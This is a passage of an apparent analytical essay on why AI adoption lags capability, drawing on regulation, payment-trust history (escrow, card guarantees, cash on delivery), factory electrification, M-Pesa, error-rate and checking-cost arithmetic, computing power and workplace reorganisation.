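General AI software has so far spread more like ride-hailing than like telehealth. OpenAI did not need government approval to release ChatGPT in November 2022, and in most countries anyone with an internet connection could use it that day. The AI Act that the European Commission proposed in April 2021 had no specific rules for general-purpose models. EU lawmakers were still negotiating such rules in November 2023, when ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users.

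Authorities intervened mostly under privacy law, and the delays lasted weeks or months. On 31 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data through ChatGPT. OpenAI blocked access in Italy and restored it about four weeks later. Google released its chatbot Bard in the United States and Britain in March 2023 but held it back from the EU until July.

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (2026). The EU's AI Act requires providers to document their models, and those with the most capable models must also assess and reduce serious risks, but it does not require general-purpose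 models to be approved before release. The Commission can act if providers fall short, usually after people have started using the model.

For a forecaster, this means steady growth with a small chance of a sudden drop. If, for illustration, the Commission had a 5% chance each year of restricting a particular popular model, the chance over three years would be about 14%. Most users could switch to a rival, so total AI use would fall much less than use of that model. Restricting all the leading models at once would be far more disruptive but much less likely.

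The EU AI Act classes systems for hiring, credit scoring and marking exams as high-risk, and their providers must meet a list of requirements before selling them. For most such systems the provider checks its own compliance, so the main burden is paperwork. The requirements were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them by up to 16 months, partly because the technical standards were not ready. Other sectors have had approval queues for decades, such as the one for software that reads medical scans.

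The rules for the same model can therefore differ depending on its use. A doctor can ask a chatbot about a drug without anyone's permission, but in most places letting a system prescribe without her requires a change in the law. In January 2026 Utah made such a change on a trial basis, allowing one company's AI system to renew certain routine prescriptions. In neighbouring states a doctor still had to sign these renewals, though the technology was just as capable there.

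## Trust: when the possible is not relied on

A patient in Utah whose prescription an AI system has lawfully renewed still has to decide whether to take the pills without asking a doctor. For forecasting, trust is best defined as a person's willingness to bear the loss if a system fails. That willingness grows when the system fails less often or when each failure causes a smaller loss. Better technology mainly makes failures rarer, while guarantees, refunds and payment rules reduce the user's loss from each one. *Trust and TAM in Online Shopping* (Gefen, Karahanna and Straub, 2003) calls such protections structural assurances. They seem to have done more than better technology to win over online shoppers, although the evidence varies in quality.

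### Card fraud in the United States

In the late 1990s many Americans were afraid to type a credit card number into a website, even though federal law already limited a cardholder's loss from unauthorised use to $50. When a cardholder reported a charge she had not made, the bank that issued the card cancelled the charge. If the thief had ordered online or by phone, the shop bore the loss, and it had often already shipped the goods.

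Visa dropped the remaining $50 charge from 1 April 2000, according to American Banker's *Visa Shores Up Web Position, Ends Fees on Theft of Card Numbers*. A MasterCard spokeswoman said her company had no such plans, but it followed in May, as CNNfn's *Worry-free Web shopping* (2000) reported. Banks had often waived the charge anyway, so experts expected the new policy to change perceptions more than practice. Fraud continued. Some estimates put online merchants' losses at 1 to 6% of sales, while fraud across all Visa transactions was 0.06%. Merchants, unlike their customers, could screen suspicious orders.

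It is hard to say how much the policy increased buying. The online share of American retail sales more than doubled over the next four years, but internet access and the range of shops also grew. Fear had already been falling before the change. In a mid-1990s survey, Georgia Tech researchers asked web users whether giving a card number online was "just plain foolish". Average agreement fell from 3.56 to 2.95 within a year, on what appears to be a five-point scale.

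For *Building Effective Online Marketplaces with Institution-Based Trust*, Pavlou and Gefen (2002) surveyed 274 buyers on Amazon's auction site. Buyers who thought the site's feedback ratings and escrow service worked well trusted its sellers more, but confidence in card guarantees made no significant difference. Pavlou and Gefen suggested that many sellers may not have accepted cards. All the respondents had already bought something, so the survey could not show whether card protection had persuaded hesitant people to start.

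*The Boundaries of Trust and Risk* (2011), a later study by the same pair, found that trust affected buying on Amazon and eBay only where the marketplace's protections were moderately effective. One plausible reason is that a buyer with very strong protection risks little, so she hardly needs to trust the seller.

### Escrow in China

Chinese buyers and sellers had no comparable protection. Few people had credit cards, and courts rarely enforced small contracts. On Eachnet, the country's leading online marketplace from 1999 to 2003, a buyer and seller agreed a price online and then arranged payment themselves. If they lived in the same city, they could meet. Otherwise the buyer usually sent the money first and hoped the goods would follow.

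Taobao, which the Chinese internet company Alibaba launched in May 2003, had few sales at first because neither buyers nor sellers wanted to risk going first. Alibaba responded with the payment service Alipay, which TechNode (2018) dates to October 2003, although Alibaba's *Fiscal Year 2020 Annual Report* (2020) appears to put the launch in 2004. Under Alipay's escrow system, the buyer pays Alipay, which holds the money while the seller ships the goods and pays the seller once they have arrived and the buyer is satisfied. Escrow changed only the order of the steps and used the same websites and postal service as before.

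Sales then grew very fast, and by 2007 Taobao had 84% of the Chinese market for sales between individuals. In Dawn's *How Alibaba unlocked the door to online shopping in china* (2013), a Boston Consulting Group director gave most of the credit for China's rapid growth in online shopping to Taobao's customer reviews and Alipay. But *Why Ebay Lost to Taobao in China*, which draws on interviews with ten users, emphasises that Taobao charged no fees and had a built-in chat tool that let buyers question sellers before ordering. These advantages could explain much of why Taobao beat its rivals. They explain less well why so many people began buying from strangers at all, though the chat tool probably helped there too.

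Escrow did not end the distrust quickly. Almost three years after Alipay's launch, *Lack of trust stifles online trade* (Zi, 2006) reported a survey in which 71.1% of Chinese internet users who had never traded online were wary of fraud. By 2012, only 5.3% of people who used online payment considered it unsafe, according to China's official internet research centre (CNNIC, 2012). The two figures don't show how far opinion had moved, because the second leaves out people who were still too worried to pay online.

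Protecting buyers can also backfire. In October 2001, before Taobao existed, Eachnet began refunding cheated buyers up to 3,000 yuan per purchase, enough to cover 98% of transactions. Eleven months later it cut the limit to 1,000 yuan and stopped covering the first 100 yuan. *More Trusting, Less Trust?* (Cai, Jin and colleagues, 2013) estimates the effects of protection from how differently this change affected cheap and expensive goods. It estimates that full protection, compared with none, made a seller 4.7 percentage points less likely to get positive feedback, against an average of 54%. Listings were also less likely to end in a sale, and product categories with more protection grew more slowly.

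Their explanation is that buyers with a guarantee will pay more, and the higher prices attract dishonest sellers in particular. Eachnet paid the refunds itself, so a cheat could keep the buyer's money and risk only a warning, with a ban after three warnings. Under escrow, the cheat never receives the money. Protection works better when the loss falls on someone who can prevent it. eBay later offered refunds too, but generally recovered the money from the seller. *Reputation and Regulations* found that eBay's programme improved sellers' quality, drove out more of the bad ones and raised total welfare by an estimated 2.9%.

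Better service can also build trust. When the Chinese retailer JD.com set up its own delivery network, customers' purchases rose by 7 to 10% at city level, according to *Hybrid E-commerce Platform*. The increase was larger for types of goods that buyers were less sure about. This is some of the best evidence on trust in online shopping, because it measures what people bought in two natural experiments. Some of the increase may have come from people who just liked faster delivery.

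### Cash on delivery in India

The Indian online retailer Flipkart introduced cash on delivery in 2010, when only 0.5% of the population used credit cards, according to Business Insider India's *These Disruptions made by Flipkart over Ten Years*. Customers order without paying, then either pay the courier in cash at the door or refuse the goods. If the parcel never arrives, they have no money to reclaim.

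The number of people using Indian e-commerce sites grew 75.6% in 2011, according to SiliconIndia's *Cash On Delivery Is Becoming A Big Hit In India*. Deloitte estimated that digital commerce in India grew about 33% a year, from $4.4 billion in 2010 to $13.6 billion in 2014, and credited this partly to wider internet access, discounts and new payment options. The growth doesn't show how much distrust alone had held people back, because cash on delivery also helped people without cards, who could not have paid online however much they trusted Flipkart.

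Cash on delivery shifted losses from buyers to sellers. Nearly 35% of cash-on-delivery orders came back to the seller, according to CIOL's *How Cash On Delivery (COD) continues to be a pain point*. At that rate, a seller who ships 100 parcels pays for 135 trips to make 65 sales, or about two trips per sale. One Indian retail executive told Indiaretailing that the system was a "necessary evil". Sellers have been trying to move customers to digital payment ever since, and newer services that deliver within minutes rely less on cash than traditional online shops do, according to Bain's *How India Shops Online 2026* (2026).

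### Company data on a provider's machines

Firms had similar doubts about cloud computing. In a 2009 survey by the market research firm IDC, 87.5% of IT executives rated security a challenge, ahead of every other concern. European firms also worried about where providers kept their data, because EU law restricts sending personal data abroad and American authorities can demand data from American companies.

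Certification dealt with part of the problem. Under the international standard ISO 27001, an independent auditor examines how a provider manages security, and every customer can use the result, including small firms that could never have inspected Amazon's data centres themselves. Providers also made contractual promises about where data would stay and how quickly they would report a breach, and they built data centres in Europe, such as the one Amazon opened in Frankfurt in 2014.

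Unlike escrow, these arrangements left most of the loss with the customer. Suppose a shop pays $1,000 a month for cloud services and loses $50,000 of sales when they fail for a day. Under typical terms it might receive a $300 credit. In 2019 a hacker copied data on about 106 million people that the American bank Capital One stored in Amazon's cloud. The regulator fined the bank $80 million, but the bank stayed with Amazon and closed its last data centre the following year. A firm's own servers can also fail or be hacked, so its managers compare the cloud with a risk they already run. Cloud computing is therefore weaker evidence than online shopping that losses must shift away from customers before they will rely on a technology.

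Microsoft tested an arrangement closer to escrow in Germany. From 2016, a subsidiary of Deutsche Telekom controlled access to customers' data there, so Microsoft could not hand it over on its own. Microsoft stopped accepting new customers in 2018, saying that customers' needs had changed. The service had fewer features than Microsoft's ordinary cloud, and evidently too few firms thought the extra protection was worth losing them.

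Reported worry about cloud security hardly fell as cloud use spread. In a 2023 survey by the software company Flexera, 79% of respondents called cloud security a challenge, although nearly all used the cloud. The comparison with IDC's survey is rough because the respondents differed, but a forecaster who expected worried organizations to avoid the cloud would have been badly wrong.

The most cautious users tend to be public bodies, defence organisations, hospitals and banks. They often move email and websites to the cloud but keep sensitive records or core systems on their own machines. Compensation can't undo a leak of medical or military records. Storing data in a European data centre doesn't fully rule out foreign access. In June 2025 a Microsoft executive told a French Senate inquiry under oath that he could not guarantee that French data would never go to American authorities without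 French approval.

### Capability and reliability in AI

An AI system is capable of a task if it can do the task, and reliable if it does so correctly nearly every time, including in unusual cases. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who expect AI to spread slowly, call the difference the capability-reliability gap. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* quotes one of their examples, a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool appeared accurate in its maker's tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms.

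Small error rates also add up over long tasks. If a system gets each step right 95% of the time and errors are independent, it completes 20 steps without a mistake only 36% of the time (0.95^20). A demonstration shows one of the successful runs. Systems that notice and correct their own mistakes do better than this, which is one reason recent models can complete much longer tasks.

Whether the remaining errors matter depends on what they cost. Delegating a task pays when

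v − c − p(1 − d)L > 0

Here v is the value saved by delegating the task, c is the cost of checking the result, p is the error rate, d is the share of errors that the check catches, and L is the loss from each error it misses. Suppose delegating a task saves $20, the system makes an error 5% of the time, and each uncaught error costs $1,000. Without a check, c and d are both zero, so the user loses an average of $30 a task (20 − 0.05 × 1,000). An $8 check that catches 90% of errors reduces the expected loss from errors to $5, so the user gains an average of $7 a task (20 − 8 − 5).

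| Error rate | Gain per task, unchecked | Gain per task with the $8 check |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | −$80 | $2 |
| 5% | −$30 | $7 |
| 2% | $0 | $10 |
| 1% | $10 | $11 |
| 0.5% | $15 | $11.50 |

Checking makes a mediocre system usable, but it also uses up much of the saving. It is worthwhile until the error rate falls below about 0.9%, when it takes more resources than it saves by catching errors. In practice d may fall as well, because people who rarely find mistakes tend to look less carefully.

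For the user, shifting losses to the supplier can have the same effect as making the system more accurate. If the supplier agreed to pay 90% of each loss, the user would bear only $100 per error and gain $15 a task without checking the output, as if the error rate had fallen from 5% to 0.5%. But the supplier would expect to pay $45 a task, more than twice what the task saves. Such a guarantee makes sense only if the supplier can prevent most errors cheaply, as a Taobao seller can by sending the goods.

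AI suppliers have so far accepted little liability for the losses their systems cause. OpenAI's standard consumer terms limit its liability to $100 or what the user paid in the past year, whichever is greater. Since 2023 Microsoft has promised to defend business customers sued for copyright infringement over its AI's output, a risk it can reduce by filtering that output. In late 2025 several American insurers asked regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from business policies, which would leave users to bear more of the losses.

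### Current error rates and the cost of checking

The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how often models guess when they don't know a fact. When it launched the test, all but three models were more likely to give a false answer than a correct one (*AA-Omniscience*, 2025). On a later version, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 answered 67% of questions correctly, the highest share the firm had recorded at that point.

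Gains in factual knowledge have not stopped models from guessing. Artificial Analysis defines a model's "hallucination rate" as the share of questions it did not answer correctly on which it gave a wrong answer instead of declining. The firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026) reports a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. Its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (late October 2026) reports 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

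These rates strongly affect the p in the formula but are not the same as it. Suppose two models each answer 60% of questions correctly, and on the rest, one gives a wrong answer 59% of the time and the other 4%. About 28% of the first model's answers would be wrong, compared with 2.6% of the second's. With the costs above and the $8 check, the first would lose about $16 per answer and the second would gain about $9. The test's questions are hard, so error rates in ordinary work should be lower. A model can also get a low hallucination rate by answering very few questions. MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate on the earlier version of the test, at 1%.

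The effort of checking AI output is harder to measure. METR, a research group that tests AI systems, ran a randomised trial in 2025 in which 16 experienced programmers did 246 tasks on software they knew well. They took 19% longer when they could use AI, but believed it had made them about 20% faster. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions and spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output. In a follow-up that METR described in February 2026, newer tools seemed to speed the programmers up, but many were unwilling to do tasks without AI, and METR considered the estimate unreliable.

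A survey that the business software company Workday published in January 2026 found that nearly 40% of the time AI saved went on correcting, rewriting and verifying its output. This figure is only a rough guide because workers estimated the time themselves, and programmers in METR's study misjudged even whether AI had made them faster.

The effort of checking also varies greatly between tasks. A programmer can run automatic tests on new code in seconds, and a lawyer can look up whether a cited case exists, but checking a legal strategy may take as long as devising one. *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of lecture slides by Narayanan, separates legal work such as translation and document search from work that needs reasoning and judgement. The formula predicts that firms will delegate the first kind sooner, even if models perform equally well at both.

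### Using AI without trusting it

People use AI heavily while telling pollsters they distrust it, so distrust doesn't seem to limit use. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had 1.2 billion weekly users, yet in AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), 64% of American adults held that view. In a 2025 survey of 47 countries by the University of Melbourne and the consultancy KPMG, 66% of people used AI regularly but only 46% were willing to trust it.

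The answers differ partly because the questions measure different things. Someone can think that AI is developing too fast and still ask a chatbot for a recipe, where an error means a bad dinner. If each error loses her $1 and each use saves her 50 cents' worth of effort, even a system that is wrong a quarter of the time is worth using. People can therefore use AI widely for such tasks while trusting it very little.

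But people can also adopt AI faster than the formula implies they should. In the KPMG survey, 66% of employees who used AI at work had relied on its output without evaluating its accuracy, and 56% had made mistakes in their work because of AI. Some of them probably judged the risk acceptable, but others may not have noticed it or may have expected their employer to bear the loss. Large, visible failures could later make them more cautious.

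Distrust seems to affect which tasks people delegate more than whether they use AI at all. In Stack Overflow's 2025 survey of programmers, 84% used AI tools or planned to, though more distrusted the tools' accuracy (46%) than trusted it (33%). But 76% did not plan to use AI for deploying and monitoring software, where an error can cut off every customer at once. AI agents have improved a lot since then, so that share has probably fallen.

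## Infrastructure and reorganisation: what else must be in place

In 1900 an American factory owner could be right to keep his steam engine, even though he could buy a reliable electric motor, needed nobody's permission to run it and risked little if it broke down. A motor needed cheap electricity, and it saved little money in a building laid out around steam. Economists use the term "complementary investment" for the equipment, skills, data, rules and reorganised work that a technology needs before it becomes profitable.

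The wait is usually short when one party controls everything, since an owner who needs both wiring and motors can order them on the same day. It is longer when separate parties have to invest, because each may hold back until the others have moved. A power company has little reason to run a line to a district without motors, and factories there have little reason to buy motors without a line. Suppose that building the line, fitting the motors and training electricians take four years each. The district has working motors in four years if everyone starts together, but in twelve if each party waits for the one before it to finish, even though the technology is the same. The work may never start, because no party earns much until the last one has finished.

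### Electric motors and the layout of factories

In 1990 the economist Paul David used the history of electric power to explain why computers had spread through American business without a visible effect on productivity. Pethokoukis (2023), in *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT*, quotes the main steps of David's argument. In 1900, some twenty years after the first light bulbs and power stations, electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power that drove factory machines. Their share did not reach half until around 1920, and productivity did not surge until then.

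*From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes factories where a single steam engine turned long metal shafts that hung from the ceiling on every floor. Leather belts carried the motion down to the machines, which therefore had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. All the shafts turned all day, even if only a few machines were working, and one broken shaft could stop a whole room.

At first, owners replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and kept the shafts. In a Connecticut textile mill, one motor drove 1,200 looms. From the 1890s some factories moved to group drive, in which each motor turned a short shaft for one group of machines. Group drive typically used 20 to 25% less coal than steam had. But fuel made up only 0.5 to 3% of the cost of production, so this cut total costs by 0.75% at most.

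The larger gains came from unit drive, which gave each machine its own motor. It usually cost more to install because each motor had to handle its machine's peak load, so the motors' combined capacity was often five to seven times what group drive needed. But it let owners arrange machines in the order of the work, run cranes overhead and put up lighter buildings. Reports that an engineering professor collected in 1901 often described 20 to 30% more output from the same floor space, machines and workers. The manufacturers who supplied them had chosen electric drive and probably overstated the gains, but the reports show that engineers already understood the advantage.

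Group drive nevertheless remained a major system through the First World War and still had defenders in 1926. David blamed the delay on "the unprofitability of replacing still serviceable manufacturing plants", since an owner with a sound steam-era building would have had to abandon it to get the full benefit. Architects and engineers also needed time and practice to work out the new layouts for many kinds of factory.

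Electric motors' share of factory power rose from under 5% in 1899 to 25% in 1909, just over 50% in 1919 and about 78% in 1929. A logistic curve drawn through the first and last figures, with a ceiling of 100%, takes nearly thirty years to rise from 12% to 88%.

Productivity rose much more abruptly. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, report that for about three decades American manufacturing output grew less than 1% a year faster than its labour and capital inputs. From 1919 to 1929 it grew more than 5% a year faster. Productivity growth sped up in 13 of 14 industry groups, which suggests a common cause. David's 1990 article and a later study by other economists attribute between a quarter and a half of the decade's gain to electrification.

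David and Wright attributed the surge to other changes as well as motors. Regional power companies cut their real prices sharply from about 1914 to 1917, after state regulation replaced control by individual towns and made it easier to finance large networks. The end of mass immigration from Europe also made labour scarce. After 1920, hourly industrial wages relative to prices were 50 to 70% higher than ten years before, which gave owners a strong reason to build factories that needed fewer people to move materials.

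### Later evidence on electrification

David worked from national totals, while *Gains from Factory Electrification* (Damron, 2025) uses reports that individual North Carolina factories filed with the state between 1905 and 1926. Cotton mills that electrified raised their output per worker by about 10% relative to mills that didn't. Mills that ran only on electricity were much more productive than those that combined it with steam or water, as David's account would predict. This second comparison is weaker evidence, because well-run mills may have been more likely to electrify fully.

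Damron also found that factories within 30 km of a hydroelectric plant were more likely to use electricity than those more than 70 km away, while factories 30 to 70 km away were no more likely to. Corporations electrified more often than partnerships or individual owners, mainly because they had more capital. An owner far from a power line could generate his own electricity only if he could pay for the equipment.

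*Powering Up Productivity* (Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues, 2020) gives the power supply a still larger role. It compares industries that used a lot of energy with industries that used little, in counties near early hydroelectric plants and counties far from them. Within 70 km of a plant, productivity in energy-intensive industries was already growing faster by 1900, and these industries had changed their equipment and mix of workers within ten years of electricity's arrival. Comparing industries without regard to location shows the same long delay that earlier historians found. This evidence suggests that factories adjusted fairly quickly once they had cheap power, and that much of the national delay was the time cheap power took to reach them.

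Ristuccia and Solomou (2010), in *General Purpose Technologies and Economic Growth*, dispute the timing of the productivity gains. In their data, the American trend began to speed up around 1909, and most of the gain of the 1920s came from a cyclical upswing. Electricity use per factory worker followed a similar path in Britain, France and Germany, but productivity accelerated mainly in the 1930s in Britain and in the 1920s in France, while Germany's long-run trend did not accelerate.

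These studies don't dispute the thirty-year rise in motor use, but they change what a forecaster should learn from it. If old buildings were the main obstacle, the forecast depends on how fast owners replace them. If the main obstacle was a lack of cheap power, places that already have it should adopt early, and their record shows how fast the others could follow.

### M-Pesa and its agents

M-Pesa, a service for sending money by phone, needed a network of shops more than new technology. Safaricom, Kenya's largest mobile operator, launched it in March 2007. A customer gives cash to an agent, usually a shopkeeper, who transfers the same amount of electronic money from his M-Pesa balance to hers. She sends it to a relative by choosing from a menu on a basic phone and entering a PIN. The relative transfers the money to an agent near him, who hands over cash. Safaricom charges fees and pays the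 agents commission.

The hard part of mobile money is keeping agents stocked with cash for withdrawals and electronic balance for deposits. City workers mostly deposit money and their families in the countryside mostly withdraw it, so village agents keep running out of banknotes and have to fetch more. Agents will do this only if they have enough customers to earn a decent commission, and customers will sign up only if they can count on an agent nearby.

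Safaricom was large enough to break this deadlock itself. It already had most of Kenya's mobile customers and a network of dealers who sold phone credit, and it signed up several hundred agents across the country before demand existed. By 2011 it had about 28,000 agents. Many Kenyans in cities were already sending money home by bus or through the post office, which was slower or riskier than M-Pesa. Surveys by the economists William Jack and Tavneet Suri found that about 43% of households had an M-Pesa user in late 2008, and about 70% did a year later.

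The central bank's permission also mattered, because Safaricom was not a bank and a strict reading of banking law might have stopped it from taking the public's money. The central bank let the service start on condition that customers' money was held in a trust account at commercial banks and that Safaricom did not lend it out. Kenya had no detailed rules for such services until years later.

Phone ownership alone would not have predicted how fast M-Pesa spread. Kenya had about 30 mobile subscriptions per 100 people when M-Pesa started, and neighbouring Tanzania had roughly the same number when Vodacom, a sister company, launched M-Pesa there in 2008. Yet after 14 months the Tanzanian service had about a tenth as many customers as Kenya's had at the same age. Vodacom had a smaller market share and far fewer agents, spread over a larger country. Tanzania partly caught up after Vodacom changed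 its fees and rebuilt its agent network. By 2017, 39% of Tanzanian adults had a mobile money account, compared with 73% in Kenya, according to the World Bank's Global Findex survey.

When Vodacom launched M-Pesa in South Africa in 2010, the country had about one mobile subscription per person, more than three times the rate in Kenya when M-Pesa launched there. Vodacom hoped for 10 million users within three years, but closed the service in 2016 with about 76,000 active ones. Most South African adults already had bank accounts, and supermarkets offered cheap transfers, so few people needed M-Pesa. In Nigeria, the central bank barred phone companies from running mobile money services, which left the work to banks and other firms that lacked a dense network of phone-credit sellers. Only 6% of Nigerian adults had a mobile money account in 2017.

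A forecast based on phone ownership would have put South Africa first and Kenya level with Tanzania. Agents per customer, the share of people without a bank account and the central bank's position would have been better guides. A forecaster could have checked all three at launch, but would first have needed to know that the service depended on them.

### Broadband, addresses and parcels

Most of the infrastructure that online shopping needed already existed in rich countries. American sellers could use card payments, street addresses, and the postal and courier networks that mail-order companies had relied on for decades. They still needed customers with fast internet access at home, which very few Americans had in 2000 and about two-thirds had by 2010. Over the same decade, the online share of retail sales rose only from about 1% to 4.5%. Broadband probably helped, but the lack of it can't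 have been the only thing holding shoppers back.

Addresses matter because a courier who can't find a house has to phone the customer or come back another day. But people can work around poor addresses. Ireland had no national system of postcodes until 2015, and more than a third of its addresses were identical to at least one other, yet online shopping was already common there. Local postal workers knew who lived where, though private couriers without that knowledge had a harder time.

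The best test of whether e-commerce depends on delivery comes from rural China. Victor Couture, Benjamin Faber and colleagues studied a programme in which Alibaba and the government subsidised deliveries to villages and installed a terminal in each one, where a manager helped people order. The programme went to 60 villages chosen at random from a sample of 100. It reduced the cost of living for only a minority of households, who tended to be younger, richer and in more remote places. The benefits came mainly from delivery to villages that commercial couriers had not served before, and the terminals added little. The researchers found little evidence that villagers earned more by selling online.

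Delivery was therefore an obstacle, but removing it did not turn most villagers into online shoppers. The trial measured effects after about a year, and habits may have changed later. Even so, a forecast based on urban use would have been far too high for newly connected villages for at least that year.

### The productivity J-curve

Reorganisation is harder to see than a power line or a parcel depot because firms rarely record it as an investment. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson built their theory of the productivity J-curve on this problem. They argue that realising the potential of general-purpose technologies, which many industries can use, such as electricity and computers, takes "larger intangible and often unmeasured investments" and a rethinking of how firms organise production (quoted on the blog of Wladawsky-Berger, a former IBM executive).

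A hypothetical firm shows how the curve arises. It has 100 employees who produce $10 million of output a year. In the first year it adopts AI, it assigns ten of them to clean up data, rewrite procedures and train colleagues. Output falls to $9 million, so measured productivity drops by 10%. The firm has also produced a new way of working, worth perhaps $1 million, but the statistics don't include it. If the ten employees had built a machine instead, statisticians would have counted it as output.

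Two years later the work is finished and the same 100 people produce $11 million. Measured productivity has risen 22% from its low point, but the real improvement is at most 10%, and part of that is a return on the earlier spending. Official figures therefore understate productivity growth while firms are building up these invisible assets and overstate it when the assets begin to raise output. Measured productivity dips and then climbs over time, roughly in the shape of a J.

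Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimated the hidden investment from share prices. Investors value firms that use a lot of computing at much more than the price of their equipment, and the researchers attributed the excess to unrecorded assets such as procedures and skills. After adjusting for assets linked to computer hardware and software, they estimated that the level of American productivity at the end of 2017 was about 16% higher than the official figure. The method probably overstates the hidden investment, because share prices also reflect market power and investors' hopes.

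The evidence for the dip is mixed. Ristuccia and Solomou found no early slowdown that they could attribute to electricity in any of their countries. Motors may have been too small a part of manufacturing then for the dip to show in national figures. Factory-level data fit the theory better. Kristina McElheran and colleagues, working with the US Census Bureau, studied manufacturers that used AI in production between 2017 and 2021, before chatbots spread. Productivity and profits fell at first, especially in older businesses. About a third of the older businesses' losses came from dropping established management practices. Firms that had adopted AI before 2017 grew faster later, but that comparison includes only firms that survived.

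The J-curve is a theory about productivity, so it doesn't predict whether use will grow. Disappointing early results look the same whether a firm is halfway through a sound reorganisation or wasting its money. Amara's law has the same weakness. A better sign is whether the firm is still paying for the reorganisation after the first year.

### Computing power for AI

AI's nearest equivalent to the power station is the data centre. The research group Epoch AI estimates in its *Data Insights* that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling about every nine months. Growth was roughly sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI notes that signs of a further slowdown are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin, enters the sales figures.

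Epoch AI estimates that capacity to run AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in many steps, grew 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for raw computing power, largely because newer chips suit this kind of work better.

If each user gives agents three times as much work as a year earlier, a 4.6-fold increase in capacity supports only about 1.5 times as many users. Heavy users can increase their demand much faster. The coding-agent use of OpenAI's own researchers, valued at the prices customers pay, has recently doubled about every month. These researchers are hardly typical, since they work for the supplier, and such a rate cannot last long. But if even a small share of office workers began to use agents the way programmers do, computing power could become the binding constraint, which it seldom is for people who ask a chatbot a few questions a day.

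Several parties have to invest before that capacity exists. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a data centre that draws a gigawatt, roughly the demand of a million American homes, takes about two years to build. If the computing power sold each quarter keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, it will be more than six times as high when the building opens as when work began, so the builder has to guess at demand in a very different market. Connecting to the grid can take longer. In 2024 the power company Dominion Energy warned that large new data centres in northern Virginia might wait up to seven years for electricity.

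Money is a further limit. The computing power a dollar buys has grown by about 49% a year, so total spending has to rise by about two-thirds a year to keep sales of computing power growing 2.5-fold annually (2.5 ÷ 1.49 ≈ 1.68). Investors have so far provided the money. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) reports that private investment in AI in the United States rose from $109 billion in 2024 to $286 billion in 2025. Most of that went to companies that build AI, so it is a poor measure of how much their customers spend on preparing to use it.

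### Company data and access to systems

To tell a customer whether an order will arrive by Friday, an AI agent needs the stock records, the lorry schedule and the customer's contract. Many firms keep these in separate systems that record the same customer under different names, and the dispatcher may be the only person who knows that one depot always runs late. In a 2024 survey of 248 data managers, Gartner found that 63% of organisations lacked the right data practices for AI or weren't sure whether they had them. Poor data is probably a smaller obstacle now than the survey suggests, because Gartner sells advice on the subject and newer models cope better with untidy records.

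The agent also needs permission to enter those systems. Until recently, engineers had to write a separate connection for each program. In November 2024 Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for linking models to outside software, and OpenAI and Google adopted it the following year. A standard makes connecting easier, but each firm still has to decide what an agent may read, what it may change and who is responsible for its mistakes. The firm may also need the cooperation of a software supplier whose interests differ from its own. In 2025 Salesforce, which owns the workplace messaging service Slack, changed its terms to stop other companies' AI tools from copying and indexing customers' messages in bulk. Customers who wanted another company's assistant to search their Slack history then depended on Salesforce, which sells a competing assistant.

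AI systems may come to do much of this connecting work themselves, but they can't give themselves the permissions.

### Redesigned jobs

Giving employees a chatbot and changing nothing else is like replacing a factory's steam engine with an electric motor and leaving the rest of the factory as it was. Suppose a loan application takes ten days, with one day of work and nine days of waiting for the next person to pick it up. If AI cuts the work by 80%, the customer gets an answer after 9.2 days. To answer in two days, the bank would have to change who approves what and how many people handle each file.

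Eleanor Dillon and colleagues followed more than 6,000 workers at dozens of firms in a six-month randomised trial of Microsoft's Copilot, an assistant built into office software. Regular users spent at least two fewer hours a week on email, but time in meetings did not change significantly. People could change how they handled email by themselves, but changing meetings requires everyone to change at once.

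In a McKinsey survey published in March 2025, only 21% of respondents whose organisations used generative AI said they had fundamentally redesigned at least some workflows. Of the 25 practices McKinsey tested, redesign had the strongest link to a reported effect of generative AI on profit. This is weak evidence that redesign increased profit, because executives reported both the redesign and the effect, and profitable firms may find it easier to redesign their work.

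An experiment with 515 start-ups gives better evidence. Hyunjin Kim, Dahyeon Kim and Rembrand Koning used case studies to teach a random group of them how other firms had reorganised production around AI. Those companies found about 44% more uses for AI than the others and earned about 1.9 times as much revenue. The revenue figure is less certain, because a few very successful companies can move the average a great deal. Both groups could buy the same AI models, so the difference came from knowing where to apply them, a part of complementary investment that costs little once somebody has worked it out.

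The companies in that experiment were small and new, so they had few established routines to undo, like a factory owner building on an empty site. Established firms may take longer, and some of the reorganisation may come from new firms replacing them. Esposito and Zhang found that by 1998, 42% of American payroll jobs were at firms that had first hired staff in 1978 or later, while employment at older firms had fallen by 5.7 million. New firms are always replacing old ones, so much of this would probably have happened without computers.

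Similar signs are appearing with AI. Two studies that Esposito and Zhang cite found that the number of new firms rose by 10 to 20% in the industries where AI could help most with starting a business. Official job figures through early 2026 don't show this pattern yet. Many of the new firms are small, and a founder who uses AI instead of hiring someone doesn't appear on any payroll.

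## How much AI is used, compared with what it can do

Most surveys count a firm as an AI user whether it has only given its staff a chatbot or has rebuilt its claims department around AI agents. A single adoption figure therefore can't show how far use trails capability. Measuring that gap requires separate estimates of what models can do, how many people and firms use them, how much of their work involves AI, and what difference that use makes.

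### What models could do

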